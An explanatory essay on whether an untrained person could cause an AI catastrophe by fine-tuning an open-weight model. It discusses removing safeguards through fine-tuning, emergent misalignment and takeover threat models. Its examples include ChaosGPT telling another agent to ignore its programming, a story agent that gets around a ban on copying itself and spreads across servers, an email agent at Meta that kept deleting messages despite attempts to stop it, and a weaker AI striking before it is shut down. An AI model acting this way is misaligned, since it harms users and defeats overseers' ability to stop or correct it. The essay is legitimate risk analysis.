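# Could a non-expert cause an AI catastrophe with a fine-tuned open model?

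## What the scenario is and what it requires

Some AI developers publish their models for anyone to download, change and run. This greatly helps researchers and small companies, few of which could afford to build such a model themselves, but the developer can no longer control what happens to the model. One worry is that a person with little skill could alter a downloaded model, out of malice, curiosity or carelessness, and cause a catastrophe. In the extreme case, AI systems would act beyond anyone's control. People who study AI risk disagree sharply about how likely this is. Some think one untrained person could do it, others think the danger lies mainly inside the companies with the strongest models, and others think open models add little risk and help defenders.

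In a hypothetical case, Mara works in an insurance office and has never studied machine learning. One weekend she downloads a free model and, with a chatbot explaining each step, trains it a little further so that it stops refusing requests. She connects it to her email, a payment account and a rented server, tells it to earn as much money as it can, and lets it act without asking her first. A week later she finds charges she can't explain and complaints of fraud from strangers. She turns off her computer and closes the server account, but the complaints continue because copies of the program are running on machines she doesn't know about.

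### The basic terms

Mara downloaded what was essentially a very large file of numbers. An AI model of this kind is a network of simple calculating units, and each connection between two units has a strength, called its weight. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the network's output, so the finished weights hold what the model has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who already has the weights pays only for the computers to run the model.

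An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. A closed model stays on its developer's machines, so the developer can monitor users' requests and the model's answers, and can cut off an account. Nobody can do that for a model on Mara's own computer, and nobody can take the model back. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of policy on open-weight AI, makes this last point about every open-weight release. Hosting sites can remove a model from their pages, but Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual users and not a motivated person, who will find a copy elsewhere.

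The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, a delay called the open-closed gap. The gap is a rough estimate of how long after a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model anyone can download a model that has it.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples or tasks. It changes the model's weights and is mostly harmless. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a general model on X-ray images, or a law firm might fine-tune one to draft contracts. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harm, chiefly its training to refuse. Closed services also add filters and monitoring. An open-weight model's refusals depend on its weights, so users can undo them with more training, and they can leave off any separate filter. Malicious fine-tuning is meant to remove refusals or to raise a model's skill in a dangerous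 field. Bengio and colleagues expect that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and they worry mostly about highly motivated users. How much skill removing them takes is disputed.

Mara also turned her model into an agent by connecting it to tools and running it in a loop. A program carries out each step the model proposes, gives it the result and prompts it for the next step. The model can therefore take many steps without a person approving each one, whereas a plain chatbot waits after each answer.

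A non-expert is someone with no professional training in machine learning or in the field where the harm would be done. This excludes a virologist making a pathogen and any machine-learning engineer. Either could do great damage with an open model, but that would be weaker evidence about what Mara could do.

### Three routes to harm

Suppose Mara had wanted to hurt people from the start but lacked the knowledge. In this scenario, the assisted attack, the altered model fills the gap by answering questions, correcting her mistakes or writing the software. The AI does what she wants throughout, so nothing has gone wrong with it in a technical sense. The important measure is uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than with other resources such as the internet. The model provides no uplift if a search engine would have helped her just as much.

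In the weekend as first told, Mara wishes nobody any harm, but the altered agent she sets to work acts against her wishes and she cannot stop it. This is called loss of control. A mild version can happen to an expert too. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026), a forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), recounts how the director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs connected an agent to her own email. It began deleting messages despite her attempts to stop it, and she had to run to her computer to halt it by hand. She regained control, whereas in the scenarios Bengio and colleagues have in mind, doing so is extremely costly or impossible.

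The person may also want the agent to escape. Bengio and colleagues note that somebody could instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that people should have less control over AI. Some users grow attached to AI systems and might want to free them from restrictions on ethical grounds. It is very uncertain how many people think this way and whether they could direct a future system to act on these views.

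In the remaining route, the spoiled model, Mara fine-tunes a model for a legitimate purpose, such as helping in her office, but it ends up behaving harmfully in ways she never asked for. Researchers have produced this effect and call it emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on a narrow task makes the model's behaviour broadly harmful. The model can do little harm if she only chats with it on her own machine. But if she publishes it and other people build products on it or connect it to tools, those systems can behave harmfully too.

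### Harm, catastrophe and takeover

A catastrophe is harm too large for society to absorb. A fraud that ruins thousands of families or an attack that shuts down a hospital is serious, but society absorbs it. There is no agreed threshold for catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sets a high one in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he reserves the phrase "civilizational devastation" for events at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Many disasters that most people would call catastrophic fall short of that threshold.

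A takeover is a loss of control so large that people can no longer decide how society is run. A catastrophe can be very bad without being a takeover, since an AI-assisted attack might kill millions while every AI system involved obeyed its user. A takeover might also, in principle, begin without any deaths. So proof that altered models help people with fraud, or even with weapons, doesn't settle much about the risk of takeover.

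"Incompetent takeover" is not an established term, and "incompetent" has been applied to different parties. In Mara's case it describes the person. The 2026 post on low-competence scenarios applies it to humanity's response, describing moderately superhuman systems that win because humanity fails to catch and contain them, as a competent civilisation would. A commenter on the post applied it to the AI systems themselves, which would improve until they were "barely competent to take over". All three versions depart from the older literature. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* observes that classic analyses of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that the AIs could take over very easily and by many paths. Without that assumption, it is much less clear whether an AI would gain anything by trying. That question may not matter if a novice simply orders the AI to try, but the attempt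 would still have to succeed.

### The five conditions

For Mara's weekend to end in a takeover, all of the following would have to hold.

1. Weights capable of the damage are available to download.
2. A non-expert can alter them in a dangerous way.
3. The altered model supplies the skill that the person lacks.
4. The harm grows beyond what the person can steer.
5. Defenders, from security teams to health agencies and governments, fail to stop it.

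Lesser outcomes need less, and the routes differ in what they need.

| Condition | Assisted attack | Runaway agent | Spoiled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable weights | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Dangerous alteration by a non-expert | Needed, on purpose | Usually needed, though an unaltered model might do if its safeguards do not cover the task | Needed, by accident |
| Missing skill supplied | Needed, as help to the person | Needed, in the agent itself: it must keep running, find resources and avoid removal | Needed only where the model acts by itself or other people rely on it |
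| Harm beyond the person's steering | Not needed, though some harms spread by themselves once begun | Needed, by definition | Needed; the person may not know that anything is wrong |
| Defences fail | Needed | Needed | Needed |

Bengio and colleagues analyse loss of control in terms of sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity. A non-expert can supply the propensity through an order or fine-tuning, and at least some of the opportunity by connecting the agent to email, money and servers. The capabilities have to come almost entirely from whoever trained the model. Much of the argument therefore depends on how capable the downloadable models are, and on whether a novice can add to those capabilities or only remove restraints.

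The first condition also requires comparing a release with what people could already do using existing models and tools. The risk it adds is its marginal risk, which may be almost zero if equally capable weights are already in circulation. But Bengio and colleagues warn that many small increases can add up to a large risk even when each release looks acceptable on its own.

Because the full scenario needs every condition at once, its probability is a product. Write *p*₁ for the chance that the first condition holds, *p*₂ for the chance that the second holds given the first, and so on:

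P(full scenario) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅

The result would be about 0.59 if each factor were 0.9, and about 0.03 if each were 0.5. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show how two people who differ moderately on every factor can reach very different conclusions. They also leave out the important possibility that more than one person may try.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea predates the forum posts of 2025 and 2026 that argue for it at length. Its best-known source is Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment. Making an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of material that is very hard and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physics had turned out differently and anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Governments could try to keep the discovery secret, but other scientists would rediscover it. Governments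 could also try to confiscate the ingredients, but those are everywhere. Extortionists, nihilists and people who merely wanted to "see what would happen" would destroy many cities.

From this he builds the vulnerable world hypothesis: if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone abhors, no dependable mechanism solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. Some people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as open, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

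The argument depends on how many people could cause the harm. If 50 million people could each destroy a city and one in a million chose to, fifty cities would be destroyed, regardless of how everyone else behaved. Bostrom adds that a technology that is harder to use can be just as dangerous if it is more destructive. If a semi-skilled team of five needed a year to build one crude nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could spend that year making a biological agent that could kill billions from a single release, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years. For open models, this means that novices who each have a small chance of success could still matter if there were enough of them or the harm were large enough.

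The argument has limits for AI. Repeated attempts help only where the outcome varies from person to person. If no downloadable model has the necessary skill, a million people will fail for the same reason. Defenders can also run the same AI models as attackers, whereas a battery and a sheet of glass offer no protection against a nuclear explosion. Bostrom accepts that a vulnerability closes once protection becomes affordable.

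He also considers accidents. In his "Type-0" vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden danger that makes devastation the default result of discovering it. He compares this to the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, which yielded 15 megatons when scientists had predicted 6. Mara's mistakes don't fit this category well, since most people who fine-tune a model or start an agent will do so without harm. The runaway agent and the spoiled model combine the accidental harm of Type-0 with the large number of people involved in easy nukes.

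The economist Robin Hanson was not persuaded by the broader worry, writing in his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that he had yet to see a data series showing that guns, germs, hacking or anything similar was letting small groups do more damage over time. He also feared that reasoning from very unlikely extremes leads to bad policy. This objection is serious because Bostrom's remedy for the worst cases is real-time worldwide surveillance.

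In April 2023 a user publicly tried something like the scenario. The user gave a free program for building agents five goals, which The Quint listed as wiping out humanity, dominating the world, spreading chaos, manipulating people to control them, and becoming immortal. The user named the agent ChaosGPT and let it run without approving each step. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023), it searched the web for the most destructive weapons, found a Soviet hydrogen bomb from 1961, and posted about it to attract followers. It also started a second agent to help with the research, which replied that it was focused on peace. ChaosGPT told the second agent to ignore its programming, but this failed, and ChaosGPT went back to searching. Its only effect on the world was two posts to an account with 19 followers.

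ChaosGPT met almost none of the five conditions. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reported that it ran on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's own service. Nobody had altered any weights, and OpenAI could have cut off the account at any time. Its failure is therefore good evidence about the models of early 2023 but weak evidence about stronger ones. The case is more lasting evidence about motive, because within weeks of agent programs becoming popular, somebody had asked one to end the human race, apparently to see what would happen. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* likewise concluded that once an AI can cause severe harm, it takes only one person to ask for it.

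"Agentic Mess", a short story written later that year by participants in the 8th AI Safety Camp, a research programme, follows a runaway agent. A small open-source group builds an agent that rewrites its own program to score better on a set of tests. The developers think most talk of AI doom is exaggerated, but they add a routine to stop the agent from running copies of itself and test the agent on a closed system first. Then they connect it to a network of other people's agents. The agent treats the ban on copying as a bug and gets around it, and by the time a developer shuts down the server, copies are running elsewhere. Deleting them makes things worse, because the copies that survive are the hardest to detect. Services fail, and blackouts and shortages follow. One agent, still trying to raise its test score, restores order in exchange for control of the infrastructure.

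The writers offered this as an illustration, not a forecast, and admitted that they were speculating about how far such self-improvement could go. Open weights matter in the story mainly when companies shut off access to their large models and some agents copy medium-sized models to other servers to keep running. Unlike Mara, the developers can write a self-modifying agent themselves. The trouble starts in that program, while the weights of the models it uses stay unchanged.

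## The view that one untrained person could cause a catastrophe

The company that runs a closed model decides which precautions to take, but anyone who runs a downloaded model makes that decision themselves, and Mara took none. The fullest argument for the view, in Andrew Dickson's early 2025 forum post *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, rests on this difference. He observes that nearly all research on keeping AI systems under control assumes an operator who wants to stay in control and will take at least basic precautions. Researchers then ask how much precaution is enough and which tests would show that a model had started to deceive its operator or tamper with its own training, but those tests don't protect anyone if the operator never runs them.

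Precautions could also lapse inside a leading company racing its rivals. Dickson takes that danger seriously, but he expects even racing companies to keep some precautions, because they have the money and a motive. Individuals and small organisations building on open models may have neither. He therefore rates loss of control in open models as at least as severe a global risk as loss of control inside a company, and much harder to reduce. Still, he calls open-source software one of humanity's most valuable public goods, says he does not support regulating open-source AI today, and wants people to look for alternatives while there is time.

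One commenter, who works on techniques for keeping control of AI, replied that Dickson was confusing studying such a technique with expecting every developer to use it, when it is only useful to developers who want control. That is a fair defence of the researchers, but it doesn't refute the main point, which is that these techniques don't restrain careless operators, because they don't adopt them.

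### Why the usual defences would not apply

When Dickson raised his worry with researchers in 2024, most answered that company models would stay well ahead, so the danger would appear in those models first and the world would have time to react. He doubts the world would react. A company that saw signs of danger might keep quiet, and researchers don't agree on what would count as a sign. Some companies would go on releasing models anyway, and governments haven't committed to stopping them. Only one company has to continue, since a single powerful open model poses roughly the same risk as several of equal strength.

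He also thinks a ban would be far harder to enforce than most people assume. It would have to cover every major country, because developers could move to any country that stayed out. Governments would have to agree on it within the open-closed gap, which he put at about a year in 2025. Weights can also leak, as Meta's Llama did in 2023 within a week of the company offering it to selected researchers. Decades of anti-piracy laws haven't made pirated films hard to find, so an effective ban might need severe penalties and extreme surveillance. He thinks that is unrealistic, at least until a catastrophe frightens people into accepting it.

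In a February 2026 follow-up, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, Dickson considers whether the defences in an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, would work for open models. Amodei relies on training models to behave well, filtering out dangerous answers, and keeping dangerous people away from powerful AI. None of these works for a model whose weights anyone can download anonymously. Amodei also explains why untrained people matter. Making a biological weapon still takes great expertise, and he fears that "a genius in everyone's pocket" could remove that barrier. Those who would gain most are disturbed, unskilled people whose lack of ability has held them back until now. Dickson complains that the essay, at nearly 20,000 words, never mentions open models.

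This is the source of the view's idea that the person could be untrained. Dickson writes mostly about "developers", who can presumably program, and his argument about precautions applies equally to them. That argument shows that nobody would be supervising Mara, but not that she could do anything terrible.

### Who would want to, and who could

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, took up the question of intent earlier, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023). The essay defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. Bengio argues from the premise that brains are biological machines, so machines can in principle match human intelligence. A computer that learned as well as a person would soon do better, because it could copy itself, pool what the copies learned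 and read far more than anyone can. Researchers already know how to train systems to pursue goals, so somebody could build a superintelligent system that does this, and the result could be catastrophic if its goals did not reliably include human well-being.

Bengio accepts that what could happen won't necessarily happen, but he argues that once the recipe is known and widely accessible, one person bent on genocide, or a handful of them, could be enough to create such a system. He lists anger at injustice, hatred, religious cults and psychotic episodes among the motives. Such people are rare, and until now they have seldom had the means to harm more than a few others. He also expects people to set an AI's goals in ordinary language, so giving it a murderous goal would take no skill.

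Building the system would take skill, though. Bengio says the fastest route involves a person "with the appropriate technical skills and means", and only later suggests that cheaper hardware and open models would let "any hacker" give such a model genocidal instructions. In 2023 he added that no model was yet intelligent enough for this to matter. His argument also leaves out what other AI systems would be doing when the rogue AI was built. A superintelligent system released among many others of similar strength might achieve much less than one released in the world of 2023.

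He also covers people who mean no harm. An AI may take a harmful intermediate step toward a harmless goal, as when a system told to fix the climate treats people as the main obstacle. Mara's agent, which committed fraud to get the money she had asked for, is a small example.

The nearest thing to an early statement of the view about fine-tuning itself comes from Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*. They noticed two trends in research: fine-tuning was getting cheaper, and new methods let many people share its cost. They argued that both would increase hazard, by which they meant how severe and how common the sources of harm are. (Risk, in their usage, also depends on how exposed and how vulnerable people are.)

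Chan and colleagues asked readers to picture many small groups that would like to carry out a chemical attack, each weighing what it would gain against the effort and risk. The gain depends on the group's motives, which cheap fine-tuning doesn't change. The effort falls if a fine-tuned model can coach the group through the work. Governments can use cheap fine-tuning too, but Chan and colleagues thought it would help them less, because governments struggle to trace attacks mainly for lack of sensors in the right places, and struggle to punish attackers because they are in other countries. An attack therefore becomes more worthwhile for all the groups, and a few more of them go ahead, which is all the argument requires.

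They acknowledged that computing cost may not be what holds an attacker back. They thought removing safeguards was extremely cheap, but were much less sure that an attacker could add a dangerous ability, since the necessary examples may be hard to find and some practical knowledge isn't written down anywhere. They didn't think 2023 models were much help with such an attack, and intended the argument mainly for later models.

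Training a model from scratch gets cheaper every year, so open weights might only bring forward what individuals could eventually do anyway. In response to this objection, Chan and colleagues estimated how long individuals would otherwise have to wait. If GPT-4 cost $100 million to train and the cost halved every nine months, it would reach $1,000 in about 12 years. A faster fall would shorten this a lot. But if the estimate is roughly right, releasing the weights gives individuals an ability years before they could have produced it themselves, and society loses those years of preparation.

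### A moderately capable AI and a careless society

Bengio's rogue AI is superintelligent, which makes the scenario easy to treat as a distant concern. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* instead describes AIs slightly above human level in the fields that matter, able to do new science but not to improve themselves rapidly. They work with human sympathisers on a dangerous virus. The work goes slowly, and some of it is described on public blogs. The people who worry about it have no power to act, and the people in charge are busy, believe the concern is overblown, or are helping. The AIs don't need a brilliant plan because the society they face keeps making basic mistakes.

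Most well-known takeover stories give the AI extraordinary abilities. The post suggests that their writers do this to persuade readers who assume humanity would respond competently. Its claim that there are no stories about extreme incompetence goes a little too far, since *Slopworld 2035*, an earlier story about the dangers of mediocre AI, has people living in an apartment block whose AI-assisted design led to black mould and rooms too narrow to use.

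To show that real organisations are careless, the post gives four examples besides the runaway email agent at Meta:

- At OpenAI, a bug reversed the reward signal during a training run. Human raters had given sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to produce the most explicit text it could in answer to anything. The team was asleep and found out when the run had finished.
- An agent inside Meta posted an answer without approval. The answer was wrong, an employee acted on it, and for a time staff could see data they had no right to see.
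- Amazon's cloud division acknowledged that attackers could get two of its coding assistants to run certain commands without a person's confirmation.
- Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had written a memo calling the company's protection of its secrets "egregiously insufficient". OpenAI later fired him.

All of these incidents happened inside large technology companies, and none came close to causing a catastrophe. Specialists made elementary mistakes, so it is very plausible that Mara would too. The OpenAI bug is especially relevant to the spoiled model, because one reversed sign changed how the model answered every prompt. But the incidents are weak evidence that a moderately capable AI could use such mistakes to defeat society, since a company that leaves an agent unsupervised for an afternoon may respond very differently to an epidemic.

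The post also lists ways society might fail. A government might order a company to switch off its safety filters for the sake of industry, or companies might skip a safety technique because it adds 2 per cent to costs. Officials might play down early warnings, even deaths, and secrets might leak to groups with no safety culture. Finally, people might openly help a visibly hostile AI because they find it exciting or profitable, or think its goals are better than humanity's. According to the post, this is more likely than an AI having to trick people into helping. It is probably the most important item for Mara's case, because she would need no skill herself if skilled people were willing to join in.

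One commenter thought that a general lack of competence would also limit the damage. They argued that a disaster that kills everyone is much less likely without rapid self-improvement, and that AI research needs many things to keep working. If AIs became good at hacking but bad at writing secure code, the internet would fill with scams and sabotaged software, chip production would mostly stop, and people would go back to paper. Nobody could then build a stronger AI. Most people would still call this a catastrophe, so the objection mainly counts against predictions of takeover and extinction. Another commenter hoped for a near miss bad enough to make organisations careful. Someone replied in agreement that most futures in which humanity survives probably include one.

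### The argument from numbers

Dickson concludes that any possible use of AI agents is likely to be "attempted at least once, by someone, somewhere in the world", however destructive, and cites ChaosGPT as an example. An attempt isn't a success, but a simple calculation connects them. Suppose *N* people each alter an open model or set one loose as an agent, and each independently has probability *p* of causing a disaster. One person avoids disaster with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them avoid it with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. So:

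P(at least one disaster) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With 100,000 people, this gives:

| Chance that one person causes a disaster (*p*) | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | about 1% |
| 1 in a million | about 9.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | over 99.9% |

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured *p*. When *p* is small, the risk depends almost entirely on *N* × *p*, the expected number of disasters, so having ten times as many people try has the same effect as making each person ten times as likely to cause a disaster. The risk also accumulates over time. If 100,000 new people tried every year, each with a one-in-a-million chance, the risk over ten years would again be about 63 per cent. People who hold this view are therefore not reassured to hear that the typical user is harmless or would fail.

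Making AI obedient wouldn't solve the problem either, because an obedient AI would also obey a murderer. One participant in the discussion of the forum post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* expects a growing number of self-improving AIs, each following its own user's intentions, unless somebody prevents it. Bengio proposed banning autonomy for models more capable than GPT-4 to take away the means of causing a catastrophe, and reducing poverty and injustice and improving mental health care so that fewer people would want to cause one. He rejected constant surveillance of every citizen because a government with that power would probably focus on keeping it.

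### Where the calculation goes wrong

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but everyone uses the same few models. If a necessary step is beyond both the best model and the person running it, *p* is zero for everyone.

Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the best downloadable model can manage the hardest step. If it can, each of 100,000 people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster. If it can't, nobody has any chance. Each person's average chance is then 1 in 100,000, the figure that gave 63 per cent in the table. But the chance of a disaster here is only about 10 per cent, because there is a nine-in-ten chance that everyone fails. Another million people would hardly change that. If the model can manage the step, however, disaster is almost certain, and thousands of earlier failures with weaker models would have given little warning of it.

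The formula also doesn't show who is likely to cause the disaster. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 people have relevant training and a 1 in 10,000 chance each of causing it, while the other 99,000 have a 1 in 10 million chance each. The total risk is a little over 10 per cent, and trained people account for about nine-tenths of it. So the argument from numbers could be sound without establishing much about the risk from Mara. She would be the main worry only if AI closed most of the gap in ability between her and a specialist, as Amodei fears it will.

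A commenter on *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* pointed out that free weights don't come with the computing power to run them on a large scale, which weaker groups lack. Another replied that getting instructions for a weapon and some help with mistakes takes very little computing power. Both are probably right, because they are describing different routes to catastrophe. A shortage of computers would hold back someone trying to run a vast number of agents, but would barely affect someone who only wants a model's help with a weapon.

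Attempts also affect one another, because people react to the early ones. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander predicts that a small disaster would come first and that governments would respond by banning open weights. He argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times more effective, so an attack that would have killed one person will first kill two. Most such attackers are also very bad at it, and the median number of deaths in the non-state incidents on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist attacks is zero. If he is right, most of the *N* people will never get to use a truly dangerous model.

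Alexander admits that this could fail, because bioterrorism is so rare and AI improves so fast that there might be no attempted attack between a slightly helpful model and a devastating one. He still expects AI-assisted hacking to alarm governments. He makes an exception for takeover by a superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it was ready, so waiting for a warning would be foolish. His reply therefore applies much better to the assisted attack than to the runaway agent.

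Another weakness of a ban that followed the first disaster is that people would still have the weights they had already downloaded, and what those weights can do isn't fixed. A commenter on Dickson's post gave the example of a large Llama model that Meta released in July 2024. By February 2025, cheap fine-tuning could turn it into a model that reasons at length before it answers, which nobody could have done when it was released. A model that is safe to release because *p* is zero may therefore become unsafe later.

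## The view that the danger lies mainly inside the leading AI companies

Many people who take AI takeover seriously agree with Dickson that careless users exist, but they don't worry much about Mara. They think an AI capable of taking over would first appear inside a company with enormous resources, months before she could download anything like it. In their view, what people did in those months would matter far more than anything she did later.

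The researchers Dickson questioned in 2024, during a week at the research centre Constellation, usually answered that the danger lies mainly inside the leading AI companies. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* calls this view "Loss of Control is Mainly a Labs Problem". The full argument is that companies that notice dangerous behaviour in their own models will stop publishing weights, or governments will make them stop, so nobody outside the companies will ever have a model that could escape control.

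That summary comes from a critic, who grants that individual researchers held subtler positions. Some people reach the same conclusion without assuming that anyone stops publishing weights. They expect that rogue AIs will exist and that stronger AIs under human control will contain them.

### Why companies would meet the danger first

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) sets out the reasoning in a simple model. Developers keep finding ways to get better performance from the same spending on computing. Each improvement lets more people build a model with a given ability, but it also lets the biggest spenders build more capable models than anyone had before. If a dangerous ability appears once a model passes some level of performance, the biggest spender reaches that level first, a mid-sized company later and an individual last. By the time an individual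 reaches it, the biggest spender's models are well past it.

The paper allows for exceptions. A developer that doesn't test thoroughly may release a model before noticing what it can do. Some specialised models, including ones used in biology, need far less computing power than a general model, so a smaller developer could build one first. The leaders' advantage also shrinks in any field where better performance stops being useful.

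The assumption that matters for Mara is that people have only the models they train themselves. It fails once a company publishes a model's weights, which, according to the paper, spreads the model's abilities immediately and irreversibly. The company's head start over her is then only the gap between closed and open models, which Scott Alexander put at about six months in Astral Codex Ten. The company still meets the danger first, but the world has much less time to act on the warning.

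### Whether a warning would lead to action

Alexander fears that a superintelligent AI might give no warning. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives reasons why a weaker AI might act before it was ready. If it expects its developer to shut it down or replace it within months, it may prefer a small chance of success to none. It may also want something short of world takeover, or overestimate itself. Clumsy early attempts would be very useful warnings to everyone else, provided people heard about them and took them seriously.

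Dickson doubts that the public would hear about such an incident. In early 2025 he thought Anthropic probably had the strongest disclosure policy of any leading company, yet Anthropic promised only summaries of tests and safeguards for models it had deployed. It promised nothing about models still in development, where the first signs of danger would probably appear. Reports from company employees in 2024 also made him doubt that companies would keep such promises. This is good evidence that nobody should count on disclosure, but weaker evidence that a company could keep a really frightening incident secret, since those employees had been willing to speak out.

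People might also hear about a warning sign and disagree about what it meant. By early 2025 researchers had published experiments in which models schemed, or tampered with the reward signal that trained them. Specialists argued over whether the results were worrying, and senior policymakers showed almost no concern. There was no agreed standard for what would count as a serious warning.

Dickson's strongest support here comes from Buck Shlegeris, who studies dangers inside AI companies for a living as head of Redwood Research, a group that develops ways to use AIs safely even if they can't be trusted. In an August 2024 post, Shlegeris doubted that catching an AI trying to escape would persuade developers to slow down or withdraw it. During the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, he had seen experts disagree even about what the text of the bill said, and he was pessimistic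 that they would quickly agree on anything more confusing.

Even if one company raised the alarm and the experts believed it, other companies might keep publishing weights because they believe in openness. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has argued that open models should be safer against unintended harm, such as a model copying itself, because more people can examine them. A developer who believed this might treat a rival's warning as a reason for more openness. Alexander reports that in 2026 over a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Meta, signed a letter supporting open weights, at a time when the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. The letter didn't commit any company to publishing its best model, but it suggests that a voluntary halt would be hard to arrange.

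Governments could impose a halt, but in 2025 none had committed to one. Even the modest parts of SB 1047 that dealt with open models drew fierce opposition, including from the AI researcher Andrew Ng and an industry alliance that included IBM and Meta. According to Alexander, some people in the US administration in 2026 disliked open weights because China produced the best ones, but had not asked for a full ban. He still expects a ban after a first disaster, because people who hate paying to prevent a threat react very strongly once it has hurt someone.

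These replies make it hard to believe that dangerous weights will never leave the companies. They don't affect the claim that the companies will have dangerous models first, or the argument that an amateur who gets hold of one can't do much with it.

### What computing power buys

That argument rests on the difference between having a model and having the computers that produced it. Alexander recalls that he and others objected to OpenAI's original plan, in 2016, to share its work openly. They assumed AI would consist of clever algorithms, so anyone who obtained one could run a leading AI laboratory. Progress turned out to need vast computing power, and he now thinks people with open weights can use a model but not improve on it. This goes a bit too far, since cheap fine-tuning later taught an older Llama model to reason at length, though Mara certainly couldn't train that model's successor.

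Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the H100, a powerful Nvidia chip. OpenAI used about 1.7 million (plausible range 1.3 to 2.2 million), which was about 17 times as much as two years earlier. SpaceXAI used the least of the five, at about 615,000. If Mara rented eight H100s, OpenAI would have over 200,000 times as much computing power as she did. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and training and half to run models for users, so a company of this size can build a stronger model while running huge numbers of copies of its current one.

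Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Owners can turn customers away, as Amazon's cloud service did when it dropped the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* gives this example and suggests that cloud companies should check who their customers are and shut down models that are causing harm.

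A few companies own most of the chips, but others can use them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that much AI computing power isn't used by the top developers. A rogue agent would therefore have many machines it could try to pay for or break into. Computing power limits what Mara can do on her own account, but it limits a runaway agent only as long as the agent can't get more.

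Participants in one forum exchange discussed whether this makes it safe to ignore people who would build a destructive AI "for the lols", as ChaosGPT's creator apparently did. One argued that it does, because an AI's power depends on the computing used to train it. They thought someone building an AI as a joke couldn't keep up with the leading projects, which were heading towards the scale of the Manhattan Project.

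The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that jokers could be ignored only if at least one of the following turned out to be true:

- Better chips and methods never put an AI as capable as a human genius in the hands of large numbers of ordinary people, such as students with access to a computing cluster.
- Ordinary people do get such an AI, but by then large institutions have used much stronger ones to make the world resilient.
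- Governments confiscate the world's AI chips or closely monitor how people use them.

Byrnes was pretty pessimistic about all three. Open weights make the first less likely, because someone who downloads a finished model doesn't pay for its training. He added that, besides people doing it as a joke, a large institution might build a destructive AI to study the threat and fail to contain it, much as dangerous viruses can leak from laboratories that study them. The "labs problem" camp would presumably agree with him on that point.

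The other participant answered that if ordinary people had genius-level AIs, there would be a great many of them, along with far more powerful AIs. A rogue AI in that world would be like a human psychopath, who is hostile to other people but not allied with other psychopaths. These genius-level AIs would threaten humanity only if a large share of them had goals opposed to it.

This is a strong argument against a takeover by scattered amateurs, each with a different agent pursuing a different goal. It is weaker if the agents all start from the same weights, because a widely copied spoiled model could give thousands of them the same harmful tendencies, although they wouldn't necessarily cooperate. The comparison also gives little reason to worry less about the assisted attack, where one hostile person with the right weapon might be enough.

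### Whether stronger AIs could protect everyone else

Shlegeris was the commenter who told Dickson that he was confusing the study of control techniques with faith that everyone would adopt them. In the same comment, he argued that the world is better off if some developers, preferably the more powerful ones, have their AIs under control, even while others run AIs with no safeguards. The controlled AIs could defend against attacks by the rogue ones and compete with them for resources and in research. A rogue AI that needs money and computers to grow would then face stronger rivals for both.

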